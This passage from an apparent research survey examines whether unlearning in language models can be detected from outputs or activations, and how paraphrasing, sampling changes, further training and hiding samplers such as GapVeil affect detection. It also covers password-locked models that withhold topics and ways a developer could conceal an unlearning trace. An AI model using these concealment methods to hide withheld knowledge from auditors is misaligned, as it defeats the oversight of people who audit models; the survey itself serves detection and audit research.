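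A user who sees only text can come close to this sensitivity by choosing the right prompts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which a model's two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. At temperature $\tau$, which controls how random the choice of token is, the odds between two tokens with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ are

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/\tau}$$

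Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a small change to the model raises one of the scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds of that token over the other rise from 1 to 1.01, and a user would need a very large number of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds rise from 1 to about 22,000, so a prompt that used to produce either token now produces the same one almost every time.

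The researchers find such prompts by sending many random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services they tested. The user has to find the prompts before the change, because the method compares a model with its earlier version.

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. *Log Probability Tracking* doesn't try to distinguish between fine-tuning, quantisation, an edited system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model) and new hardware, since any of them could affect users. These general tests are therefore a baseline for detectors of unlearning. A classifier that does no better than a general test, and also can't separate unlearning from fine-tuning, adds nothing to it.

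#### What fine-tuning leaves inside the model

Ordinary training also leaves traces in a model's activations, and these can reveal what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as learning false facts about baking cakes or giving risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 random texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations for each of the first five tokens.

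When they translated these averages into words, the results often described the training data, even though the texts were unrelated to it. Using these results, a language model acting as investigator identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only exchange up to 50 messages with each model and its original did so for 39%.

The researchers suspect overfitting. Every training example has the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by always representing that subject, even when the input is about something else. The same could happen in unlearning, because a forget set is also narrow. Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces considerably, and when there was as much unrelated text as original text, the investigator mostly failed. A retain set might have a similar effect in unlearning.

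Broad training on varied conversations left minimal or no traces of this kind. Even so, Sun and colleagues' text classifier easily distinguished the chat-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B from the original. The two findings are compatible because a change can be easy to detect without revealing what the training was about. They suggest that fine-tuning controls should include both narrow and broad training data, since a detector might confuse unlearning with only one of them.

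### How many alarms would be correct

False alarms matter more because companies often alter their models. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and quantisation among the changes that companies make to models already in use. It also notes that a company can change a system's behaviour without touching the weights, for instance by replacing a safety filter. In Gao and colleagues' audit, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. Chauvin and colleagues used their log-probability method to monitor 189 services every hour for over four months. At six of the companies running these services, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year.

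Some of these differences result from accidents or dishonesty. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* recounts that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed significantly from those of the official models. Unlearning could explain such a difference, but it is not the most likely explanation.

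Even without this problem, most alarms would be false if unlearned models are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is unlearned, and that a detector gives the right verdict on 95% of unlearned models and 95% of all others. The probability that a flagged model is really unlearned is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

If 100 of 10,000 models had undergone unlearning, the detector would flag 95 of them and 495 of the other 9,900, so about 16% of its alarms would be correct. In the detection experiments, half of the answers come from unlearned models, and at that proportion 95% of the alarms would be correct. An investigator who already has good reason to suspect a particular model is closer to the second case.

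Now suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 models have undergone some other change, and the detector flags half of those because their answers resemble an unlearned model's.

| Group | Models | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 100 | 95 |
| Changed in another way | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Unchanged | 6,900 | 345 |

Only about 5% of the alarms are now correct. Asking each model more questions can remove the random errors, so that the detector flags all 100 unlearned models and none of the unchanged ones. But the 1,500 false alarms in the middle row remain, because those models consistently give suspicious answers. The share of correct alarms rises only to about 6%.

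Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have undergone unlearning, and a detector catches all 100. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, it can flag at most 100 of the other 9,900 models, or about 1%. Chen and colleagues' experiments included four models that had not undergone unlearning, but showing that the false-alarm rate is that low takes about 300, with varied histories and no false alarms among them.

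## Whether larger models are easier to detect

Chen and colleagues state in their published abstract that "larger LLMs exhibit stronger detectability". If so, unlearning would be hardest to hide in the most capable models, where developers have most reason to use it. The claim is based on their text detector's results on models unlearned with RMU. Wizwand lists the results for MMLU prompts, and Wizwand's *Unlearning Detection on UltraChat (test)* lists those for conversational prompts. The WMDP column gives results for prompts on the removed topic, for comparison.

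| Model | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.56% | 53.68% | 50.14% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.24% | 78.87% | 67.60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.07% | 76.90% | 65.07% |
| Yi-34B | 94.37% | 95.77% | 87.46% |

On conversational prompts, the detector performs at chance for the smallest model but is correct about seven times in eight for the largest. By the earlier majority-vote calculation, bringing the error below 5% would take three UltraChat answers from Yi or 21 from LLaMA.

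The rise appears only in text-based detection, only after RMU, and mainly on unrelated prompts. On WMDP prompts, Yi scores less than four points above Zephyr and slightly below Qwen. In Wizwand's *Unlearning Detection on UltraChat*, text accuracy after NPO is above 99% for all four models. Activation accuracy, presumably after RMU, ranges from 99.15% to 99.86%. If each test set held 710 answers, the activation detector made one mistake on Yi and six on Zephyr. These scores are all too close to 100% to tell whether larger models are easier to detect.

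### Four models from four families

Four models are very few for judging a trend, and the middle two are out of order. If size had no effect and every order of the four accuracies were equally likely, they would match the order of the model sizes at least this well 17% of the time (4 of 24 possible orders). The UltraChat results have the same order as the MMLU results, but they aren't independent evidence because they come from the same models.

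LLaMA's lead over the larger Qwen could be chance. It is 2.0 points on MMLU and 2.5 on UltraChat, each about one standard error with 710 answers per test. Even so, there is no sign that detection gets easier between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the trend depends on Zephyr, the smallest model, and Yi, the largest.

A bigger problem is that the gains in accuracy don't match the increases in size. MMLU accuracy rises by 25 points from Zephyr to LLaMA, which has only about one billion more parameters, but by 19 points from Qwen to Yi, which has 20 billion more. Something other than size probably accounts for much of the first gain. Different organisations trained the four models on different data and taught them different styles of answering. Zephyr's developers also used UltraChat conversations for its chat training, which may have made its answers to such prompts unusually stable, though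 that wouldn't explain its MMLU result.

Answer length could also matter, because every extra word gives the detector more evidence. Let $k$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between the two versions of a model, and $n$ the number of tokens in an answer. By the inequality used earlier, a text detector's accuracy is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{nk}{2}}$$

whenever this is below 1. With $k = 0.00125$, the limit is 59% for 50-token answers, 68% for 200 and 85% for 800. A model that writes four times as much therefore doubles the detector's greatest possible advantage over guessing, even if each word carries the same trace. In their abstract and slides, Chen and colleagues describe no attempt to match the four models for answer length or for strength of unlearning.

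### How strongly RMU acts on each model

Li and colleagues tuned RMU separately for each model. For Zephyr, they set the target length $c$ to 6.5 and the retain weight $\alpha$ to 1,200, and edited layers 5 to 7. For Yi, they set $c$ to 300 and $\alpha$ to 350, and edited layers 13 to 15. Chen and colleagues found traces of unlearning within those layer ranges, so they may have used similar settings.

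A distant target and a low retain weight would both let Yi's activations on ordinary text move further. It is unclear how much further in relative terms, because activation vectors start at different lengths in different models, so a target of 300 may be less extreme in Yi than in Zephyr.

Li and colleagues measured how these settings affected the two models. The last row gives the score on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 judges the quality of multi-turn conversation.

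| Test | Zephyr-7B, before → after | Yi-34B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 |

Both models end up not far above the 25% that guessing gives on WMDP, but Yi started higher, so it lost more on hazardous biology (44.6 points, compared with 32.5 for Zephyr). Size could therefore indirectly make unlearning easier to detect, because a larger model has usually learned more and a developer has to suppress more to reach the same final score. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would have to match either the models' final scores or the number of points they lost, and the two designs might give different answers.

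It is less clear whether RMU did more collateral damage to Yi than to Zephyr. Yi lost twice as many points on MMLU as a whole, but only about a quarter as many on MT-Bench.

One method can also have very different effects on different models. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied NPO to Zephyr, its accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 64.5% to 45.7%. Qwen3-32B showed no measurable forgetting, scoring 81.5% before NPO and 83.0% after it. If a detector failed on a model like Qwen3-32B, the cause might be weak unlearning rather than the model's size. Ataee and Triantafillou also classified the methods by how far the changes spread, and the classification differed between Zephyr and Qwen. They also tested two Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters, which are more closely related, and each method fell into the same class on both. This is a reason to look for the effect of size within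 one model family.

### The explanation from layers

Chen and colleagues attribute Yi's high text accuracy to the number of layers that show a trace. They found a shift along the first singular vector in three of Yi's layers, but report one in only layer 7 of Zephyr.

If they followed Li and colleagues' settings, RMU edited three neighbouring layers in each model, so the larger model didn't have more edited layers. A fair comparison would include layers 5 and 6 of Zephyr. If these showed no shift, the trace would be more widespread in Yi, but the different values of $c$ and $\alpha$ could still be the reason.

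Zephyr's activation results also fit this explanation poorly. On UltraChat, the activation detector was 99.15% accurate on Zephyr, while the text detector was 50.14% accurate. The trace clearly reached the smaller model's last layer but left almost nothing in its words that the text detector could use. The number of affected middle layers doesn't explain why more of the trace reaches Yi's words. A more direct test would run the same passages through the original and unlearned versions of each model and compare their next-token probabilities. A much larger divergence per token for Yi would mean that the difference in accuracy comes from the models' word choices. If the divergence were about the same for both models, answer length or the detector itself would be the more likely cause.

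### One family in six sizes

*Seamless Deception*, the study of models that withhold knowledge, contains the only published comparison of different sizes within a single model family. Ashok, Armstrong and May used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At each size, they made a model withhold a topic in one of two ways and tried to recognise the model from short stories it wrote.

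In the first, they changed the weights by training with DPO. A third of the training examples taught the model to prefer refusing questions on the topic. Another third taught it to answer the same questions correctly when they came with a secret password. The rest were ordinary instructions. In the second, they left the weights unchanged and added a standing instruction to reveal nothing about the topic unless the user gave the password.

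The detector reliably recognised the DPO models at every size. It did worse on the instructed models as they grew.

This series is better controlled than the comparison of Zephyr, LLaMA, Qwen and Yi, because the models are closely related and the researchers used the same training recipe throughout. But it can't confirm that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The detector was trained on stories from the same model it was tested on, and in that easy setting its accuracy on gradient-trained models was above 96% for all the models and topics in the main experiments, so it had almost no room to rise. The series does provide some evidence that the trace of changed weights doesn't fade with size, at least up to 32 billion parameters and for training this forceful. A subtler method such as RMU might give different results.

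### Why instructions become harder to detect

The researchers also tried to detect instructed versions of Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and scored no better than chance on any. They tested no gradient-trained model above 32 billion parameters, although a reader could take their abstract, which reports random performance "on any model exceeding 70 billion parameters", to include models with changed weights. Of the four models, only Llama3-70B has a published size.

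Changed weights and added instructions affect unrelated prompts in different ways. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with text $y$. A detector of unlearning compares

$$\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x) \quad\text{with}\quad \pi_{\theta_u}(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_u$ the changed ones. A detector of an instruction $s$ compares

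$$\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x) \quad\text{with}\quad \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid s, x)$$

An instruction to say nothing about athletes doesn't apply to a request for a story about a lighthouse. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would write the same stories as it would without it, and no detector could beat guessing. Larger models generally follow instructions more precisely, so their output distributions with and without the instruction should be closer together. When unlearning changes the weights instead, the model has no separate instruction to ignore, so a more capable model doesn't undo the change on unrelated prompts.

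This account fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly. *Seamless Deception* only conjectures that better concealment is an ability that emerges with scale without anyone training for it. It adds that some apparent jumps in ability may come from the choice of metric.

That caution applies to their own results above 70 billion parameters. The detector always gave every test story the same label, which scores exactly 50% on a balanced test. This can happen because the stories are indistinguishable or because the detector's training went wrong. Detectors with eight and seventy billion parameters did no better than the usual one-billion-parameter detector, but that doesn't rule out a training failure. The researchers trained the small detector with a learning rate of 0.0005, which is high for adjusting all the weights of a language model. If they kept that rate for the larger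 detectors, training could easily have failed there too. Gao and colleagues' token-matching test needs no training, so it could show whether the stories differ at all.

A company that hosts a model can use a hidden instruction to withhold a topic, and a user whose text detector finds nothing can't rule this out. An auditor who has the weights can run the model without the company's instructions, as Ashok and colleagues recommend.

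### Models in use in late 2026

No published detection experiment appears to use an unlearned model larger than Yi-34B. Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B date from 2023, and LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. By late 2026, all four are several generations old and much less capable than the leading commercial models, which are probably also far larger, although their developers rarely publish parameter counts. GPT-5, the newest model in either study, came out in August 2025, but the researchers could only give it instructions, not change its weights, because OpenAI doesn't release them.

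Newer models differ in more than size. Many write much longer answers, which would help a text detector if each word still carried as much evidence of unlearning. Many also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's feed-forward blocks. Li and colleagues applied RMU to one such model, Mixtral-8x7B, and lowered its accuracy on WMDP biology from 74.8% to 34.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 67.1%. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion for any one token, so it is larger than Yi by the first measure and smaller by the second. The four models that Chen and colleagues tested use all their parameters for every token, so they can't show which measure matters if detectability does depend on size.

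## Whether the trace survives paraphrasing, changed sampling and further training

In the detection experiments, the classifier received each answer unedited, and the models had no further training after unlearning. In practice, a company might paraphrase answers before users see them, change the sampling settings, or train the model further. Chen and colleagues call the traces "persistent" in their abstract. They varied the model, the unlearning method, the prompts and the classifier, but describe no test of these three changes. *Seamless Deception*, which builds on their work, doesn't describe one either. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a detector can still tell an unlearned model from its original after any of these changes, so the evidence is indirect.

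### Paraphrasing

Sun and colleagues tested how well a classifier can identify which model wrote an answer after another model has rewritten it. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each answer, translate it into Chinese or summarise it in one paragraph. They also tried removing the punctuation and formatting and shuffling the words. They trained a new classifier for each kind of altered text. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on five companies' chatbots, on four open models with chat training, and on the same four models without chat training. Guessing would give 20% for the chatbots and 25% for each group of open models.

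| Text given to the classifier | Chatbots | Open models, chat-trained | Open models, no chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

The shuffled-text result shows that a model's choice of words is distinctive even without their order. But a paraphrase replaces many of the words and a translation nearly all of them, so the models must also differ in what they say. ChatGPT, for example, tended to give long explanations, while Claude was more concise, and summarizing the text removes much of that difference.

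Paraphrasing could hurt a detector of unlearning more than one that tells different companies' chatbots apart, because an unlearned model is much closer to its original than those chatbots are to each other. If the unlearned model and its original give the same answer, as the two versions of Yi-34B did to the question about clustering algorithms, a paraphraser may remove most of the remaining difference.

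The models without chat training are the nearest comparison to unlearning because they were the hardest to tell apart before paraphrasing. Paraphrasing lowered the classifier's accuracy by 15.6 points on these models, leaving about 75% of its advantage over guessing, and by only 4.1 points on the chat-trained versions, leaving 94%. If a detector of RMU on LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept 75% of its advantage, its accuracy on MMLU answers would fall from 78.87% to about 72%, and a majority vote would need 13 answers instead of 7 to bring the error below 5%. The real loss could be much larger, because the models without chat training came from different companies, while an RMU detector has to distinguish two versions of the same model.

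#### What a paraphraser can remove

A paraphraser that treats both models' answers alike can't raise the ceiling on a detector's accuracy. How far it lowers the ceiling depends on whether the trace is in the content or in the wording. Imagine an ideal paraphraser whose output depends only on an answer's content, which we can write as $m(x)$ for an answer $x$. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the two models' answers, $P_m$ and $Q_m$ the distributions of their content, and $P'$ and $Q'$ the distributions of the paraphrases. Then

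$$\mathrm{TV}(P',Q') \le \mathrm{TV}(P_m,Q_m) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the distance between the content distributions is only 0.1, no detector can exceed 55% accuracy on the paraphrases, however different the original wording was. Real paraphrasers keep some of the wording, so more of the trace would survive.

NPO's trace should survive paraphrasing better than RMU's, because NPO damages answers on every topic and a faithful paraphrase keeps the errors. RMU can leave answers on unrelated topics fluent and correct, so more of its trace may be in the wording, which paraphrasing changes.

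A detector trained on unaltered answers might give every paraphrased answer the same label, because the paraphrases would have GPT-4o mini's style. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by training new classifiers on the rewritten text. An investigator could paraphrase the training answers too, but would have to guess which model the company uses for rewriting. Someone who can read the original model's activations doesn't have this problem, because the model computes them before any rewriting.

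A company could also tell the model to write differently. Sun and colleagues asked the four chat-trained open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and new classifiers still identified the model with 93.0% accuracy. When they asked for plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy was 91.4%. But a length limit could interfere more with detecting unlearning, because a faint trace may only be visible over many words.

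### Changed sampling

A sampling rule turns a model's token scores into a choice. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $\tau$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The lower the temperature, the more sampling favours the highest-scoring tokens. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, always takes the top token. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

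Chauvin and colleagues showed with near-tied prompts that a low temperature magnifies small changes in the scores. But it also makes the model choose the most likely token more often, so the change has fewer chances to affect the text. The table gives the approximate evidence, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, from a single choice between two tokens when unlearning raises the score of one by 0.1.

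| Temperature | Scores tied before unlearning | Scores 2 apart before unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.00053 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00035 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 makes the tied choice 16 times as informative and the other choice about a twentieth as informative. It can therefore make a trace easier or harder to detect, depending on how often the model's choices are nearly tied.

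Truncation can also either hide the trace or make it easier to detect. It hides any change in the probabilities of tokens that both models leave out. But if unlearning moves a token across the cutoff, only one of the models can produce it at that position. A detector with access to both models' probabilities could then identify the source from a single occurrence of that token.

#### Training at one setting and testing at another

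A detector may fail at a new sampling setting because sampling changes some of the same features of the output as unlearning. RMU makes a model less confident on the removed topic, and a higher temperature also makes its word choices more varied. If a weak version of RMU's effect reaches unrelated prompts, the detector might learn to treat unusual words as a sign of unlearning. It could then flag the original model at a high temperature and miss the unlearned one at a low temperature.

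Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pairs of sampling methods apart from the answers of the chat-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B. Accuracy was highest, at 59.6%, for greedy decoding against sampling from the full distribution, and lowest, at 50.0%, for full sampling against top-k, which is no better than guessing. With five temperatures from 0 to 1, the classifier picked the right one 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

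They conclude that answers from one model are hard to separate by sampling method. Changed sampling probably isn't a serious problem for a classifier that tells companies' chatbots apart with 97% accuracy, but it may be one for a classifier that looks for unlearning. Chen and colleagues' text detector scored 67.60% on LLaMA-3.1-8B's conversational answers after RMU, only eight points above the best result for sampling methods, and 50.14% on Zephyr-7B's. A change of sampling could therefore alter the text as much as unlearning does, or more.

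Sun and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on answers generated with the same sampling settings. They used the companies' default settings for the chatbots, greedy decoding for the chat-trained open models, and a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty for the rest. Models from different companies are therefore recognisable under several settings, but the study did not test whether a classifier trained at one setting works at another. An investigator who can choose the temperature could match it to the training data, or train the detector on answers generated at several temperatures.

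### A sampler that hides forgotten questions

Tiwary and colleagues did change the sampling of unlearned models, but for a different purpose. They designed a sampler called GapVeil to stop an outsider from noticing which questions a model has been made to forget. It works as follows:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The unlearned model computes how likely it would have been to write the same draft.
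3. If the unlearned model finds the draft much less likely than the original does, the sampler rejects it. The original then writes another draft without the rejected one's content words, apart from words that were in the question.
4. The user receives the first draft that passes. If three redrafts all fail, the user receives the draft that came closest.

The usual measure for the comparison is the average difference in log probability per token. For a draft $y$ of $n$ tokens in answer to a prompt $x$, it is

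$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_u$ the unlearned ones. Suppose someone asks where a forgotten author was born and the original drafts "Seoul". The unlearned model finds that word very unlikely, so $G$ is large, the draft fails, and the original has to answer without it.

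The sampler works only if the two models differ clearly on forgotten material. Where an unlearning method leaves too small a difference, Tiwary and colleagues first train the unlearned model further to widen it. This extra training alone makes the forgotten questions easier to spot. For gradient ascent, it raised the attacker's advantage from 0.10 to 0.30, which the sampler then reduced.

The sampler narrowed the attacker's advantage across eleven unlearning methods from 0.10–0.37 to 0.11–0.15. The advantage fell from 0.37 to 0.12 for GradDiff and from 0.23 to 0.11 for RMU, but the sampler didn't lower it for CEU or gradient ascent, which started at 0.11 and 0.10. This attacker uses the abnormality score, so one who looks for signs other than refusals and repetition might do better.

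#### What it would do to a detector of unlearning

GapVeil should also make it harder to tell that a model has undergone unlearning at all, because the original model writes every answer. On an unrelated prompt, the first draft usually passes, so the user receives exactly what the original model would have written. Tiwary and colleagues didn't test whether GapVeil makes unlearning harder to detect.

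Let $Z$ be the probability that the first draft passes. The sampler's output can differ from the original's only when the draft fails, so the total variation distance between them is at most $1-Z$ if both sample at the same temperature. A text detector's accuracy is then at most

$$\frac{1 + (1-Z)}{2} = 1 - \frac{Z}{2}$$

If 98% of first drafts pass on unrelated prompts, no detector can exceed 51% accuracy on single answers. This is a stronger guarantee than paraphrasing offers, because it holds whether the trace is in the content or the wording.

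The guarantee weakens when the sampler rejects harmless drafts. On the MUSE news articles, the average retain score (the share of correct content words in answers about retained material) fell from 0.569 to 0.380 with the full procedure. Tiwary and colleagues attribute this to names and phrases that the forgotten and retained articles share. Answers that avoid the obvious words might then be a trace of unlearning themselves. On TOFU, by contrast, with 10% of the authors removed from an eight-billion-parameter model, the average retain score rose from 0.631 to 0.955, because the answers now came from the undamaged original model.

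The drawback is that the company has to keep the original model in service. If someone had asked for their data to be deleted, a model trained on it would still be answering questions. If the aim was to remove hazardous knowledge, only the test that rejects drafts would keep it from users. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that the widened difference could reveal the deleted data to anyone who obtained the weights, so the method is unsuitable for open models.

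Au and colleagues propose a similar goal, behavioural indistinguishability, which means that an observer should not be able to tell from the outputs whether a particular question is among the forgotten ones. They leave building such a defence to future work. A model damaged equally on every topic would meet this goal but would still be easy to tell from the original model.

### Further training

Training an unlearned model again could undo the change that unlearning made, so that the trace fades. It could also add a trace of its own. Both can happen at once. Let $u$ be the shift that unlearning causes in a model's average answer, as the detector represents it. If later training undoes a share $\rho$ of that shift and adds a new shift $v$, the total is

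$$(1-\rho)\,u + v$$

Suppose $v$ is perpendicular to $u$ and the detector's boundary lies halfway along $u$. The detector will label most answers "unlearned" until the training has undone half of the original shift, and "original" after that. A general test for changes could still detect $v$, so the model could look altered even after the detector labels most of its answers "original".

#### Evidence that training undoes unlearning

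Several studies have found that further training can reverse unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a small amount of fine-tuning restored lost behaviour. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten content tends to return even when the new training data is harmless and doesn't overlap with it. Ideally, this wouldn't happen with a reference model retrained without that content, because it never learned it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*, where training on retained examples alone raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from around 50% to nearly 100%.

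*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Unlearning may make a model less likely to express some knowledge while leaving the structure created by earlier training intact for later training to act on. The theory covers only gradient ascent and NPO, and only knowledge learned in fine-tuning, so it doesn't cover RMU or the WMDP knowledge that Chen and colleagues removed, which models learn in their original training.

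These studies all measure whether knowledge returns, not whether the trace disappears. A model could answer virology questions correctly again and still phrase its history answers differently from the original model.

#### Which parts of the change revert

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used principal component analysis to rank directions by how much LLaMA-3.1-8B's activations on forget-set text vary along them. They then measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each direction, and how much of that movement further training reversed.

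Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant directions, the few that account for most of the variation. Those changes were also the easiest to reverse, often by more than 90%. Changes along the minor directions were much more durable. From a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that $T$ steps of further training reverse along direction $k$:

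$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. The table shows the formula's predictions when the most dominant direction has reverted by 90%.

| Variance, relative to the most dominant direction | Share of the change reversed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 1/10 | 21% |
| 1/100 | 2% |

This matters for detection because RMU's trace in the final layer may lie in minor directions, where even a small shift can stand out. Xiao and colleagues also predict that the unlearning shift along each direction is roughly proportional to the standard deviation in that direction. If so, the minor directions are about as informative as the dominant ones after unlearning, and more informative after further training. A detector that reads activations might then still work after much of the removed knowledge has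 returned.

This is a conjecture, because Xiao and colleagues measured activations on forget-set text and didn't train a detector. Their formula also assumes that the new training data has the same dominant directions as the forget set, which may not be true of ordinary fine-tuning data.

A method based on these findings directs unlearning towards the minor directions. With ordinary RMU, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, then recovered to 54.6% after further training to reverse the unlearning. With the new method and CIR, which removes shared directions from each update, accuracy fell to 31.7% and recovered to only 43.3%. Unlearning that is harder to reverse may also leave a trace that is harder to remove.

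#### When the trace is damage

Ataee and Triantafillou tried to reverse unlearning in eleven versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, each unlearned with a different method. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the WMDP questions. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. A detector that recognises a model mainly by such damage may not lose accuracy at the same rate as the model regains knowledge. Ordinary training on good text might repair the model's writing without restoring what it forgot, or the damage might outlast the training. Measuring accuracy on the removed topic can't distinguish between these outcomes.

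The effect of further training also depends on the data. None of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood fine-tuning attacks in general, but the paper's own method, K-FADE, held up better than the others when the new text was WikiText, which is not focused on the removed topic. A company that updates its model with general text might therefore keep most of the unlearning, and perhaps most of the trace.

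The same paper shows that a company can add the original unlearning update to the weights again after fine-tuning. This takes little compute and again lowers accuracy on the hazardous questions. Because the change to the weights is the same, it would probably bring back a similar trace, so a detector trained on an early version of the model might also work on later versions.

#### Evidence that training adds its own trace

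Fine-tuning leaves detectable changes even on prompts unrelated to its data, as Gao and colleagues found with programming code. Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that what a model learns to imitate can matter more than its starting weights. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and another on answers from Gemma2-9B. A classifier could tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

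They also did the reverse, training two different models on the same dialogues from ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the Llama and Gemma models apart with 96.5% accuracy before this training, but only 59.8% afterwards. If the same training can hide most of the difference between two companies' models, it might also hide the fainter difference between an original and its unlearned version. But 59.8% is better than guessing, and a majority vote over about 70 answers would cut the error to roughly 5%. This training also turned base models into chat models, so a brief update to a finished model would probably have a weaker effect.

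To find out whether the trace of unlearning survives further training, a researcher would have to give the original model the same training and then compare the two models. An unlearned model that is later trained on new data may be easy to tell from the untouched original, but the new data could explain the difference.

A developer who wanted to hide the trace could apply Sun and colleagues' result by training the unlearned model on the original model's answers to ordinary questions. This might make the two models write alike on unrelated prompts. But Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers relearned forgotten examples after training only on retained data, so the developer would have to check that the training hadn't undone the unlearning.
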